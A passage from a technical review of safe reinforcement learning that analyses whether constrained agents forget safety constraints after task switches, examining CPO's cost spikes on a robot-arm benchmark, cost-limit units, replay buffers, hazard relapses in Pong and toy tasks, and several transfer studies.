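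Most of that cost came from one agent. The five runs had a mean cost of 8,388 and a standard deviation of 14,744. Because costs cannot be negative, a spread that wide means one run must have contributed at least 80% of the total. If the plotted curves are averages over the five seeds, the spikes may largely reflect a single run.

Sudden jumps seem unusual for CPO. SafePO's welcome page reports that, on the library's own tasks, CPO's cost per episode varied less during training than that of Lagrangian methods. It is therefore reasonable to suspect the change of task. But CPO can also exceed its limit without any forgetting, because of the sampling and approximation errors in its updates that are listed in OmniSafe's *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*.

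### Explanations for the first spike

Coursey and colleagues suggest that CPO forgets to respect the constraint when the reward changes. Whether this explains the first spike depends on when the violations begin. The arm starts its first episode on the button with the weights it had at the end of the faucet task. If it knocks over the mug straight away, its safe behavior has failed to generalize to the new task, and later training cannot be the cause. Only violations that begin after some updates on the button could come from forgetting, and the study does not separate these from immediate violations.

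The agent might not stay cautious on a new task because the arm has to take a new path. The mug stands between the arm and the goal, so a new goal changes both the direction of the reach and where the mug is likely to be. The agent could have learned one route around the mug to the faucet without learning to avoid mugs in general. The grid-world agents in Poisoned Apple failed in a similar way when they ate poisoned apples that they could see in the new layout.

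The agent may also start exploring again after a task switch. Movements that closed the faucet no longer earn the same reward, so training pushes the agent towards different ones, and some of these pass through the mug. This can happen without its actions becoming more random. By default, SafePO gives no bonus for varied actions, so if Coursey and colleagues kept that setting, nothing in the objective directly encouraged more random actions after a switch.

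CPO may also never have learned to satisfy the constraint reliably. Its total cost on the faucet task was high, though this includes early training, when the arm was still learning to move. It would help to check CPO's cost over the last few episodes before the switch. If that was already well above the limit, the spike would mean that CPO's poor safety got worse, rather than that it lost a constraint it had learned to satisfy.

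Normalising observations could produce the same pattern. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods* shows an environment wrapper that does this by rescaling each input according to the values seen so far. If the code for the arm experiment used this wrapper and created a new environment for each task, the rescaling would reset at every switch. The network would then receive different numbers for the same mug in the same place, and the arm could hit it even though no weight had changed. Coursey and colleagues do not describe how they handled normalisation. A reset would affect all the algorithms, including those on the walking robots, where violations also rose after task switches under every method.

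### What the second spike adds

When the button task returned, the agent had already trained on it for 2 million steps, and CPO succeeded at every attempt by the end of training, so the path past the mug was no longer new. The second spike is therefore much better evidence of forgetting than the first, since the agent had trained on the drawer and the faucet in between.

Even so, the arm may have forgotten how to push the button and spilled the coffee while relearning. CPO's success on the button fell by 0.24 on average between visits, with a standard deviation of 0.38. These figures would fit one run that lost all of its success and four that lost about 0.05 each. If that one run also caused most of the cost, the lost skill could explain the second spike without any separate loss of caution. The results for individual runs would show whether it did.

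The second spike doesn't rule out a problem with normalisation either, because the rescaling would have restarted both times. It also doesn't distinguish forgetting caused by the drawer from forgetting caused by the faucet, because the arm went straight from the faucet to the button both times, and habits from the faucet could have interfered.

Re-testing the agent on the button task, with the normalisation also fixed, could settle most of this. A high cost at the end of the first faucet visit would show that the agent's caution had not transferred. Any rise in cost from the end of the first button visit to the start of the second would show how much of the constraint the agent had forgotten.

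### The agent without a spike

Safe EWC, which subtracts five times the cost from the reward, showed no spike at either switch. Coursey and colleagues say it maintained its safety constraints. But they note that it succeeded only 14% of the time, compared with 85% for CPO, and that it probably prioritized safety over performance.

The results for each task complicate this. On the button, the task used to demonstrate the spikes, Safe EWC's total cost was 42,172 per visit, five times CPO's, so it must have incurred much of that cost at other times during training. A smooth cost curve around a switch can mean either that the agent retained what it had learned about the constraint or that its violations were spread over the rest of the visit. On the faucet and the drawer, Safe EWC's costs were low, but it succeeded at only 3% and 0% of attempts. Those visits provide little evidence about whether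 an agent that can do the task would retain the constraint.

The size of the penalty may explain the low success. Coursey and colleagues chose the factor of 5 for the walking robots but kept it for the arm, where a mug lying flat reduces the reward by 450 at every step. The mug stands in front of the goal, so an agent trained with this penalty could do best by barely reaching forward.

### A limit of 25, but 25 of what?

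CPO, PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID all had a cost limit of 25. Coursey and colleagues kept this number from the walking tasks because "25 degrees should be fine" as a tilt for the mug, which treats the limit as an angle. But their formal definition applies the limit to cost added up over time, and the SafePO documentation compares an episode's total cost with the same limit of 25.

If the arm experiment did the same, its limit was far stricter than intended. A total cost of 25 over 500 steps allows an average tilt of 0.05 degrees, and a single step at 25 degrees would use up the whole allowance. A mug lying flat for half an episode has a cost of 22,500, so even if the mug never tilted otherwise, the arm could do this in only one episode out of 900. A limit of 25 lets the walking robots speed on 2.5% of steps, but on the arm it is less than 0.06% of the greatest possible cost.

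The published totals are consistent with a limit that the agents could not meet, but this reading depends on a guess about units. The walking-robot figures suggest that each total adds up one average episode cost per update. If so, an agent exactly at its limit of 25 per episode would total 2,500 over the 100 updates of a visit. Every algorithm exceeded that total on every task. CPPO-PID, which had the lowest average cost, would have had about 240 per episode on the faucet task and 50 on the button task.

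A limit this tight could explain why the Lagrangian methods barely learned. At the default size of 20,000 steps, a batch contains 40 episodes. If the mug lies flat for half of one episode and stays upright in the other 39, the batch has an average cost of about 560, which is 537 over the limit. CPPO-PID adds this excess to its running total, and each later batch without a spill subtracts only 25. Undoing one accident would therefore take about 22 such batches, more than a fifth of a visit. If accidents happen more often than that, the penalty keeps growing until the arm has little incentive to move.

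PPO-Lag would have a slower version of the same problem. SafePO changes the penalty weight λ with Adam, an optimiser that scales its steps to the size of recent gradients, so a steady excess moves λ by roughly the learning rate however large the excess is. With the rate of 0.032 used for the arm, an agent that was always over its limit would have a λ of about 3 after the first visit and 19 at the end of the sequence. SafePO divides the combined reward and cost signal by 1 + λ, so the weight on reward would fall to about a quarter and then to 5%. (The use of Adam would also slow the fall in λ that the plain update rule predicts for damaged walking robots, from 0.85 per update to about 0.03. Over a million steps, that could still bring a λ of 1.7 down to zero.)

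CPO had the same limit and learned all three tasks, so the limit cannot be the whole explanation. CPO may have learned them because it carries no penalty over from past violations, so after a batch without spills it can take an almost ordinary step towards more reward. With rare but very high-cost accidents, most of its updates could be of this kind. That would also help explain why its costs were no lower than PPO's on two of the tasks. If so, CPO, the agent at the centre of the forgetting claim, learned its tasks partly because its constraint was often inactive.

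The tuning could also have made the Lagrangian methods more cautious. Coursey and colleagues chose settings by final reward minus final cost over five test episodes, so knocking over one mug at the start of an episode would have lowered the score by about 9,000. An arm that never went near the mug would have avoided this. But they tuned CPO the same way, and it still learned to reach past the mug.

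Raising the limit to 12,500, or 25 degrees at each of 500 steps, would make it too loose, because the arm could knock the mug flat at the start of more than a quarter of its episodes and still comply. A better experiment would assign a cost of 1 to each step on which the tilt exceeded 25 degrees. A limit of 25 would then allow the arm to tilt the mug too far on 5% of steps, close to what the walking robots were allowed.

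### PPO and SAC on similar tasks

Coursey and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they tested only on-policy algorithms, which are designed to learn from experience the current policy has just gathered. Off-policy algorithms store old experience in a replay buffer and reuse it many times. Wołczyk and colleagues used an off-policy algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), for the original benchmark and warned that their results might depend on features particular to SAC.

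Dziarmaga, Arczewski and colleagues, in *On-Policy Algorithms for Continual Reinforcement Learning (Student Abstract)*, compared PPO and SAC on five arm tasks, including closing a faucet. None of the tasks had a hazard or a constraint cost. The agents trained for a million steps on each task, with 20 random seeds per method. The researchers measured forgetting as how far success on each task had fallen by the end of the sequence.

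Adding this fall to the final success rate gives the success that the agents had reached when they finished training on each task:

| Training | Algorithm | Success when learned | Success at the end | Success lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | PPO | 0.435 | 0.164 | 0.271 | 62% |
| | SAC | 0.976 | 0.212 | 0.764 | 78% |
| EWC | PPO | 0.390 | 0.375 | 0.015 | 4% |
| | SAC | 0.868 | 0.817 | 0.051 | 6% |

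Without protection, SAC lost almost three times as much success as PPO, mainly because it had learned more than twice as much. The two agents' losses are much closer as shares of what each had learned. PPO's low forgetting score on these tasks is therefore not evidence that on-policy agents are better at retaining what they learn.

Dziarmaga and colleagues found that EWC removed nearly all of the forgetting for both algorithms, but in Safe Continual World it reduced PPO's average loss of success only from 0.39 to 0.32. One possible reason is that Dziarmaga and colleagues' setup was similar to the original benchmark, where each task has its own output layer. The strong forgetting in Safe Continual World may depend partly on the network's design, and a constrained agent with separate output layers might also lose less constraint satisfaction.

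Earlier tasks also helped SAC with later ones more than they helped PPO. Without protection, SAC's forward transfer was 0.458 out of a maximum of 1, while PPO's was about zero. If on-policy agents carry so little skill from one arm task to another, they may not carry over mug avoidance either, which would favour the new-path explanation for CPO's first spike. A constrained version of SAC might then have a smaller spike on a new task. But SAC also rewards varied actions, which could send the arm into the mug more often.

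For constraint forgetting, the replay buffer could matter more than either of these differences. The rule about the mug is the same in every task, so an agent that kept its old experience would keep learning from old spills while it practised a new task. But Wołczyk and colleagues reset the buffer when the task changed, and found that this was the main limit on transfer, even when an agent trained on the same task twice. With an empty buffer, a constrained SAC agent would have no more information about its earlier violations than a CPO agent does.

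## Agents that forget hazards while training on a single task

An agent that becomes good at avoiding a hazard can run out of examples of it, even if its task never changes. Two older experiments suggest that the agent may then stop avoiding the hazard. *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Reinforcement Learning* (Lipton, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) described agents that kept returning to fatal mistakes they had already learned to avoid. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) found a similar pattern in the video game Pong and showed that it largely disappeared when learning stopped. Neither study used a cost limit. When the agents failed, they either lost their future reward or received a fixed penalty.

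### A hill with a drop at the top

Lipton and colleagues trained deep Q-networks (DQNs). A DQN estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then acts as well as possible. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally a random one. When an action earns a reward *r* and leads to state *s′*, training moves the estimate towards the target

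$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

Each update uses a random sample from the agent's replay buffer.

In Adventure Seeker, a toy problem built to expose the failure, the agent stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1. Each move takes it about 0.01 left or right, with random noise of similar size. Its reward at each step equals its position, so it earns the most near the top, but if it goes past 1 it falls off and the episode ends. The agent should climb and then turn back a safe distance from the edge.

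The DQNs received no penalty for falling, but they had a strong incentive to avoid it. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, an agent that stays near position 0.9 can expect a total discounted reward of about 90, while an agent that steps over the edge gets no further reward.

The DQNs quickly learned almost the right rule. But as training continued, they switched back and forth between this rule and always moving right, and their falls settled at a constant rate. The same thing happened in Cart-Pole, a standard test in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. They never stopped dropping the pole or running the cart off the screen.

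### How avoidance removes its own examples

Lipton and colleagues blame the changing contents of the training data. On the hill, their explanation works as follows:

1. The agent falls many times, and the buffer fills with examples in which moving right near the edge earned nothing. Training lowers the estimated value of that move.
2. The agent starts to turn back before the edge, so it collects few new examples of falls.
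3. New experience pushes old experience out of the buffer. Once the agent has gone as many steps without a fall as the buffer can hold, no examples of falls remain.
4. Training continues on the safe part of the hill, where higher is better. The same network weights also determine the value of moving right at the edge, so that value drifts.
5. When it rises above the value of moving left, the agent walks off the hill again and the cycle restarts.

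The drift in step 4 is a general property of neural networks. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) studies it as "churn", meaning unexpected changes in a network's outputs for states that were not in the latest training batch. An agent that kept a separate table entry for each state would not have this problem, because changing one entry does not affect the others.

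A larger buffer only delays the loss. Suppose an agent falls 1,000 times in its first 100,000 steps, never falls again, and keeps all its experience. Falls make up 1% of its data after those 100,000 steps but only 0.01% after ten million.

In a recent experiment on simulated parking, skill faded at about the time this explanation predicts, although the task did change. Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained agents for 500,000 steps on each of four kinds of parking space in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*. PPO, which has no replay buffer, lost the first skill when the task changed, as in the group's 2025 study. SAC, with a buffer of a million steps, kept it until around step 1.25 million. A quarter of the buffer still came from the first task then, so the skill began to fade before the examples ran out. Both studies measured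 parking success, not crashes.

Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting is Everywhere*, measured forgetting more directly in a DQN on Cart-Pole, using ten seeds. They trained a copy of the network on data the original network had generated. Such data contain nothing new, so if the network's predictions change on average, it has lost information. The DQN forgot even though the task stayed the same, as Lipton and colleagues had supposed. But forgetting rose while the agent was learning fastest and then declined, which fits less well with a failure rate that never falls. The measure covers the network's predictions in general, so it could miss a loss confined to a few dangerous states.

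### A separate memory of danger

Lipton and colleagues tried to break the cycle with a second network, the danger model, which predicts whether a state will lead to a catastrophe within a few steps. After each catastrophe, the agent adds the last few states before it to a list of danger states and the earlier ones to a list of safe states. Half of every training batch for the danger model comes from each list, so the model keeps seeing old accidents however rare new ones become. The DQN's target then includes a penalty for entering a state that seems dangerous:

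$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-\lambda_f\,d(s').$$

Here *d*(*s′*) is the predicted probability of a catastrophe and $\lambda_f$ sets the size of the penalty.

In Cart-Pole, an ordinary DQN typically had 4,000 to 5,000 catastrophes. In early trials, some agents with a danger model had only a few hundred catastrophes and then survived for millions of steps. Other runs failed because the model predicted danger only in the last five moves, when the agent could no longer save the pole, so Lipton and colleagues extended the warning period to 20 moves. In Adventure Seeker, all the agents with a danger model stopped falling within 14 runs, according to the 2018 version of the paper.

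The stored accidents may not fully explain why the danger model helps. When Lipton and colleagues made a DQN train more often on its past failures, without a danger model, it did no better than an ordinary DQN. If the only problem were a shortage of examples, this should have helped, at least while the buffer still contained some failures. The danger model also penalises states several steps before an accident, which teaches the agent to stay further from danger. Its estimates can then drift more before it has an accident.

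A memory of only recent accidents would help separate these effects, and Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) built one in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*. Their method, MICE, stores the unsafe states that the previous version of the policy visited and adds a cost to states that resemble them. On single tasks with a cost limit of 25, MICE greatly reduced violations during training compared with methods such as CPPO-PID. Remembering old accidents cannot explain the improvement, because MICE does not keep them for long.

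Gao and colleagues attribute the violations to a different error, the underestimation of future cost. They compared the future cost that CPO and CPPO-PID agents predicted with the true average over 1,000 episodes, and the predictions were consistently too low. An agent looking for the lowest cost tends to pick actions whose cost it has underestimated by chance, and training then bases further estimates on these low ones. A constrained agent can therefore keep breaking its limit on a single task without having forgotten anything.

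Concern about forgetting hazards still influences new designs. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) trained a network to predict when a simulated four-legged robot was about to fail. They kept unsafe experience in a separate buffer and drew a fixed share of each batch from it, because they expected the network to forget old kinds of failure as the robot improved. They give this expectation as a reason for the design, not as an experimental finding.

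### Pong with learning switched off

Saunders and colleagues came closer to isolating the cause. They penalised a Pong agent whenever its paddle entered a forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen. The penalty was 46 points larger than the best score their agents achieved, so entering could never be worthwhile. The agent learned to avoid the zone most of the time, but its rate of entries levelled off above zero.

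Their agent used A3C, an on-policy algorithm without a replay buffer, and in this experiment it updated the network every 20 steps. Such relapses can therefore occur even when there is no buffer to empty. An agent without a buffer loses its examples of a hazard almost as soon as it stops touching the hazard.

A3C samples actions from the policy's probabilities, so an occasional entry into the zone could be chance. To test this, Saunders and colleagues compared sampling with always taking the most probable action, and normal learning with a learning rate of zero. They counted the attempts to enter the zone by a companion agent that was penalised in the same way but blocked from entering.

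| How the agent chose actions | Learning rate | Attempts per episode | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, by probability | 0.0001 | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Always the most probable | 0.0001 | 0.079 | 0.017 |
| At random, by probability | 0 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Always the most probable | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the agent kept learning but no longer chose actions at random, the rate rose from about one attempt in 83 episodes to one in 13. Turning learning off cut the rate by three quarters when the agent still chose at random, and to zero when it always took the most probable action. Random choice explains the few attempts that remained after learning stopped, but continued learning caused most of the relapses.

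Sampling actions may even have protected the agent while it was learning. If the probability of the forbidden move rises to 0.1, an agent that samples its actions will soon try the move, receive the penalty and make the move less likely again. An agent that always takes its most probable action won't receive the penalty until the forbidden move has become the most probable one.

Saunders and colleagues also tracked the probability of the forbidden move after the agent had mastered the game. It kept varying between about $10^{-9}$ and 0.3. Some of that range may reflect different situations in the game, since they do not report following a single one. But a policy-gradient update has almost no direct effect on an action with a probability of $10^{-9}$. If the probability in one situation did rise from about $10^{-9}$ to 0.3, the cause must have been training on other situations, which changed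 weights that the network uses in both.

These swings also limit what the zero-learning-rate test can show. Switching learning off freezes the policy at one moment, and a policy frozen at a bad moment could have attempted the move repeatedly. The grid-world re-tests have the same limitation because they measured each agent's safety at a single point after retraining. Testing copies of an agent saved at different times would show whether its safety was stable.

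### Missing examples or unstable updates?

Saunders and colleagues conclude that catastrophic forgetting caused the relapses. The control shows that the updates caused them, but not why. The training data may have lacked examples of the hazard, or the updates may have been so noisy that they would have disturbed the policy whatever data it saw.

In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with language models that separates the effect of data order from other effects of training. They studied group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which generates several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer is correct, none is above average, and the problem contributes nothing to the update. A problem that the model always answers correctly therefore drops out of training, much as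 a hazard does once an agent avoids it.

Shen and colleagues collected answers that had earned above-average reward during a GRPO run and trained two fresh copies of the original model to imitate them. One copy saw the answers in the order GRPO had produced them, and the other saw them shuffled. They then measured how far success on each problem had fallen from its best level during training. In six combinations of model and subject, the average fall was 4.7 to 12.4 percentage points with the original order and 2.8 to 7.2 with the shuffled one. The original order led to more forgetting in every combination, even relative to how much the model had gained.

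The data order produced by a learner's progress can therefore cause forgetting, even when the set of problems is fixed. Replaying earlier successes reduced forgetting in all six combinations. But the copies trained on shuffled data also forgot, so order was not the only cause. The experiment also measured skill at logic, mathematics and programming, not hazard avoidance. Nobody appears to have repeated the Pong comparison with a current algorithm and a cost limit.

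### What a cost limit changes

A cost limit could make this kind of forgetting less likely. If a walking robot settles at its limit of 25, a batch of 20,000 steps contains 500 unsafe ones, so every update includes fresh examples of the hazard. The Pong agent, by contrast, tried to enter the forbidden zone only about once in 100,000 frames. Forgetting through avoidance should therefore be most likely when the limit is close to zero or the agent stays far below it.

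A constrained agent can also relapse because its penalty weight changes, which could not happen to the penalised Pong agent, whose penalty was fixed. In PPO-Lag, the penalty weight λ falls during safe periods, and *SGPC* (2026) notes that this can push the policy back into unsafe behaviour even on a single task. The agent may still predict the cost of a hazard accurately but give it less weight.

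Setting the learning rate to zero would not show whether forgetting or a falling λ caused the violations, because it would stop the harmful updates in both cases. Researchers would need to hold λ fixed while the network keeps learning. If violations still returned, a falling λ could not be the cause, but the errors in predicted cost that Gao and colleagues found might be.

Relapses during training on a single task also affect how to interpret violations after a task switch. *CSPO* (2026) measures relapses by how long each violation lasts and by the share of training rounds, after the first 30% of training, in which average cost exceeds the limit. Measuring CPO on the robot arm the same way would show whether the spikes in violations that Coursey and colleagues reported at the start of a task were unusual, or whether CPO had similar bursts in the middle of a task.

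A task switch can also remove the feedback that keeps relapses short. On the hill and in Pong, an agent that returned to the hazard immediately got new evidence that it was harmful. If the new task lacks the hazard, the agent gets no such evidence until it returns to the old task. If the new task keeps the hazard, like the mug beside the robot arm, the agent gets that evidence from its first mistakes.

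## Safe policies carried over to new navigation and robot tasks

Several studies trained an agent to be safe on one task, moved it to another and counted its constraint violations there. These transfer tests measure whether safety carries over to the new task, but not whether the agent remains safe on the old one.

*FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2024) moved a simulated robot to a layout with more hazards and a real robot arm to new obstacles. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) switched a simulated robot from pressing buttons to reaching goals. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2020) changed the rewards and withheld the cost signal. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) made a walking robot go faster.

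None of the four studies retested an agent on the hazards of its first task after further training. The three that used navigation tasks from Safety Gym or Safety-Gymnasium therefore did not test whether agents forget constraints on those tasks. The results from 2020 and 2024 are too old to be a good guide to how safe current agents are, but they still help show which changes of task are risky.

| Study | Change of task | Cost penalised afterwards? | Violations before | Just after | Later |
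|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, simulation | PointGoal1 to PointGoal2 | Yes | Cost of about 1.4 per episode | Slightly higher | Lower |
| Cao and colleagues, real arm | Familiar obstacles to new ones | Yes | Not given | Collisions in 50–60% of tests | 20–30% of tests |
| Mani and colleagues | PointButton1 to PointGoal1 | Yes, with a limit of 10 | Cost of about 16 per episode, averaged over training | Plotted only | Lower with fine-tuned safety representations |
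| Yang and colleagues | Old rewards to new ones | No | Plotted only | Not given | Higher without a separate constraint interpreter |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | Walking at 0.3 to 0.4 metres per second | Yes, through a safety critic | Plotted only | Plotted only | Falls about 5% of the time over all further training, or 15% without the critic |

### More hazards of the same kind

In PointGoal1, a point-like robot drives to a goal while avoiding hazards. PointGoal2 has more unsafe areas and more types of them. In an experiment by Cao and colleagues, the robot saw only a small camera image. The agent used a world model, a network that predicts the next image, reward and cost, to practise on imagined episodes. It first trained for a million steps on recorded episodes from PointGoal1, then for 500,000 steps in PointGoal2 itself, still with a penalty for cost.

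The safe agent's cost in PointGoal2 began slightly above the level it had reached in PointGoal1 and soon fell. Cao and colleagues plot this rise without giving a figure, but their results for DreamerV3, a similar agent that ignores cost, help to put it in context. After training on recorded data, DreamerV3 had a cost of 82 per episode in PointGoal1 and 367 in PointGoal2, about 4.5 times as much. The safe agent's cost might therefore have risen from 1.4 to about 6 even if it had been exactly as careful as before, so the slight rise doesn't show that it had become less careful.

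Cost can also rise without any change of task. When Cao and colleagues moved the agent from recorded episodes of PointGoal1 to live practice in PointGoal1, its cost rose from 1.5 to 3.4 in the first 20,000 steps, while its reward stayed at 18.7. After 500,000 steps its cost was 0.2. In the other four tasks, cost fell from the start. Some of the early rise in PointGoal2 could therefore come from the move to live practice rather than the new hazards.

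The method has two features that ought to protect the old task. It freezes the original policy and trains a new one beside it. Both policies propose an action, and the agent chooses between them at random, favouring the one with the higher score

$$\tilde Q(s,a)=\frac{Q(s,a)}{\hat Q^*}-\frac{Q^c(s,a)}{\hat C^*},$$

where $Q$ and $Q^c$ are the estimated future reward and cost, and $\hat Q^*$ and $\hat C^*$ are the largest values each could take. The method also keeps the old recordings and mixes them with new experience. The frozen policy can't forget anything, although the estimates used to choose between the two policies can still change.

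The agent would probably pass a re-test in PointGoal1, because PointGoal2 gives it plenty of practice with similar hazards. A harder test would be to train the agent in PointGoal2, then in PointGoal1, and then re-test it in PointGoal2, because the middle stage would have fewer hazards and some types would be missing.

A change of appearance was harder for the agent than a denser layout. Cao and colleagues moved it from PointGoal1 to a version of the same task that looks like a building site. The agent struggled to finish the task because it did not recognise the hazards or the goal. It had tied the rule about what was dangerous to particular images, although the rule itself had not changed.

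They also tested the method on a real Franka robot arm, which had to touch a target without hitting obstacles. The arm learned from 200 recorded movements, 50 of which included a collision. It was then tested in three new set-ups, one with obstacles of a different shape, one with a target of a different shape, and one with more obstacles. It hit something in 32 of 60 tests before practising in the new set-ups, and in 14 of 60 after practice that updated the network only 40 times. The published results don't include a collision rate for the original set-up, so it is unclear how many of the initial collisions were due to the change.

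### From pressing buttons to reaching goals

In PointButton1, the robot must press the right button while avoiding fixed hazards and moving obstacles. Pressing a wrong button also incurs a cost. Mani and colleagues trained CPO agents on this task and then moved them to PointGoal1, with a cost limit of 10 on both tasks. The two tasks normally give the robot different sensor readings, so the researchers merged these into a single set that records the distance and type of the nearest object in each direction.

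Some agents also had a safety representation, a second network that estimates from the robot's current state how many steps remain before it reaches an unsafe one. After each episode, the method labels every state with the number of steps that passed before the next violation, or with 80 if there was none within 80 steps. The network learns to predict the probability that a state's label falls in each group of four steps. The policy receives these probabilities along with its ordinary sensor readings.

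CPO agents that transferred their old policy to PointGoal1 learned faster than agents that started from scratch. Agents that also transferred the safety representation and kept it frozen learned faster still. Agents that continued to train the representation in PointGoal1 also kept to the cost limit better. Mani and colleagues show these results as curves averaged over five runs and do not state how cost changed in the first episodes after the transfer.

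The transferred policies may not have been safe to begin with, in which case they can't show whether constraint satisfaction survives a change of task. Averaged over all of training on PointButton1, the cost per episode was about 16 for an ordinary CPO agent and about 15 for one with a safety representation. Both exceed the limit of 10, although the averages include early training, before the agents had learned anything. Cao and colleagues also trained CPO on PointButton1, for ten million steps, and its final cost was 76, compared with 25 for PPO-Lag.

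These two tasks would otherwise suit a test of forgetting well. PointGoal1 has no moving obstacles or wrong buttons, so training there gives the agent no reason to keep avoiding them. Returning the agent to PointButton1 with learning switched off would show whether it still avoids them. The safety representation could be tested the same way. Its frozen version would still contain whatever it had learned about moving obstacles, but the version that keeps learning uses a store of episodes that discards the oldest first. After enough time in PointGoal1, the store would contain no examples from PointButton1.

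However, agents that trained a new representation in PointGoal1 eventually performed better than agents with a frozen one from PointButton1. Mani and colleagues attribute this to the different arrangement of hazards. An operator might therefore have to choose between a network that retains what it learned about the old hazards and one that suits the new ones, or keep a copy of each.

### New rewards without a cost signal

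Yang and colleagues built HazardWorld to test whether an agent could learn a new task while following safety rules written in English. A rule might limit how many times the agent may step on lava, set a minimum distance from water, or forbid entering water after the agent has walked on grass. People recruited online wrote 984 rules for a grid world and 2,381 for a robot version based on Safety Gym.

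The agent has two parts. A constraint interpreter reads the rule, marks the forbidden squares on a map of the agent's surroundings, and predicts how many violations the rule allows. A policy network then uses the map, the predicted limit and a running count of violations to choose an action. After safety training, the researchers froze the interpreter and trained the policy further with new rewards and new rules. In the grid, the reward for one key changed from 3 points to −3. The robot version added four goals.

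During this second stage, the environment no longer penalised violations, but the interpreter still marked the forbidden squares, so the agent kept its own estimate of danger. In the robot version, the researchers continued to use CPO, which needs a measure of cost that the interpreter presumably supplied. The experiment therefore removed the true cost signal but not all information about cost.

For comparison, Yang and colleagues trained a single network that took in both the rule and the surroundings, without a separate interpreter. In the grid, after the rewards changed, this network had more violations than the two-part agent and in most cases also earned little reward. They conclude that it could not transfer its understanding of the rules. The two-part agent had up to 1.8 times fewer violations than the alternatives, but the paper shows these results only as bar charts, with no measure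 of variation between runs.

Another test makes it less likely that the single network misread the new rules about distance. With the original rewards and unfamiliar distance rules, it kept within the limits, though it earned little reward. If it exceeded them after the rewards changed, as the overall pattern suggests, then further training or the new rewards must have contributed. The test with the original rewards was not a re-test, because the agents had not yet trained on the new ones.

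The comparison also can't isolate the effect of removing the cost signal. That would require a third agent, a single network that kept receiving the true cost while it learned the new rewards. If its violations stayed low, the missing signal would be the cause, but if they rose anyway, the network's design would be the likelier cause.

### Faster walking and more friction

Srinivasan and colleagues used a safety critic, a network that estimates the chance that an action will lead to failure. Let $\mathcal I(s)$ be 1 if state $s$ is a failure, such as a fall, and 0 otherwise. The critic learns from

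$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)=\mathcal I(s)+\big(1-\mathcal I(s)\big)\,\gamma_{\text{safe}}\,\mathbb E\big[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\big],$$

and the agent rejects any action with an estimate above a threshold. In most of their experiments, $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$ was 0.7 and the threshold was 0.1. A fall that is certain to happen in six steps then has a value of 0.7⁶ = 0.12, which is enough to rule out the action, but one that is seven steps away has a value of only 0.08. The critic can prevent an imminent fall but does little long-range planning.

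The agents learned an easier task first and then a harder one. The critic from the first task still blocked actions on the second. A simulated four-legged robot learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second and then trained to walk at 0.4. It fell around 5% of the time during this further training, while an agent without a critic fell about three times as often. A robot hand that had learned to turn a cube by 90 degrees then had to turn it by 135. The agent with the critic dropped the cube less often than agents trained by other methods, but the agent without a critic became better at the task.

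The agent without a critic had never trained under a safety constraint. Its falls show how dangerous the new task is for an agent that learned the old one for reward alone, but not how a constrained agent becomes less safe. Srinivasan and colleagues plot failures during the first stage but do not state the rates, so it is hard to tell how much switching tasks raised them.

They also tested a change in dynamics by increasing the friction under the robot's feet by 25%. They report that the method still worked but give no separate fall rate in the text. Their theoretical guarantee is weaker in this case because it depends on the critic correctly predicting failures on the new task, and the critic learned its predictions under the old friction. An action that was safe on a slippery floor could trip the robot on a rougher one.

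The old critic seems to have overestimated the risk of failure. When the researchers let it keep learning during the faster-walking task, the robot earned considerably more reward, which they attribute to correcting the critic's excessive pessimism. An outdated safety estimate can therefore reduce performance without causing harm. But this critic's first stage of training included many failures, and estimates learned mostly from safe data can behave quite differently.

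### Cost estimates learned from safe data

*Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2024) studied agents that learned from recordings and then practised on the same task. Most recorded steps were safe and had zero cost, so the network that estimated future cost learned to predict almost no cost. The training method also raised the estimated cost of actions that were not in the recordings, to discourage the agent from trying them. The estimates therefore depended more on whether an action was in the recordings than on whether it was dangerous.

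Chen and colleagues checked the estimates by ranking actions by estimated cost and comparing that order with the order of the costs that followed. A correlation of 1 would mean the two orders were the same, and −1 would mean one was the reverse of the other. Across two tasks and two ways of choosing the actions, the correlations ranged from −0.43 to 0.17, and three of the four were negative. Refitting the estimates to the same recordings without the extra penalty on unfamiliar actions raised the correlations to between 0.13 and 0.83.

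The researchers stress that bad estimates make agents too cautious. In one task, where a ball earns reward by moving in a circle, the agent's cost fell from 11 to 0 early in live practice, but its reward also fell from 166 to 55. Their results include the opposite problem as well. Four of the agents in their main comparison began live practice under the cost limit of 20, and a fifth of the way through, three of them were over it:

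| Task | Cost before live practice | After a fifth of it | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circling | 11 | 0 | 18.5 |
| Ball, running | 3 | 22.1 | 23.0 |
| Car, circling | 14 | 71.1 | 24.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 180.5 | 15.4 |

The HalfCheetah agent's reward rose from 113 to 1,696 over the same period, so much of its extra cost probably came from learning to run. Wrong cost estimates and a wrong penalty weight may also have contributed. On the circling-ball task, one method finished training on recorded data with a penalty weight of about 1,500, but live training needed about 0.65. This is an extreme case of the mismatch Spoor and colleagues found between tasks, even though the task here had not changed.

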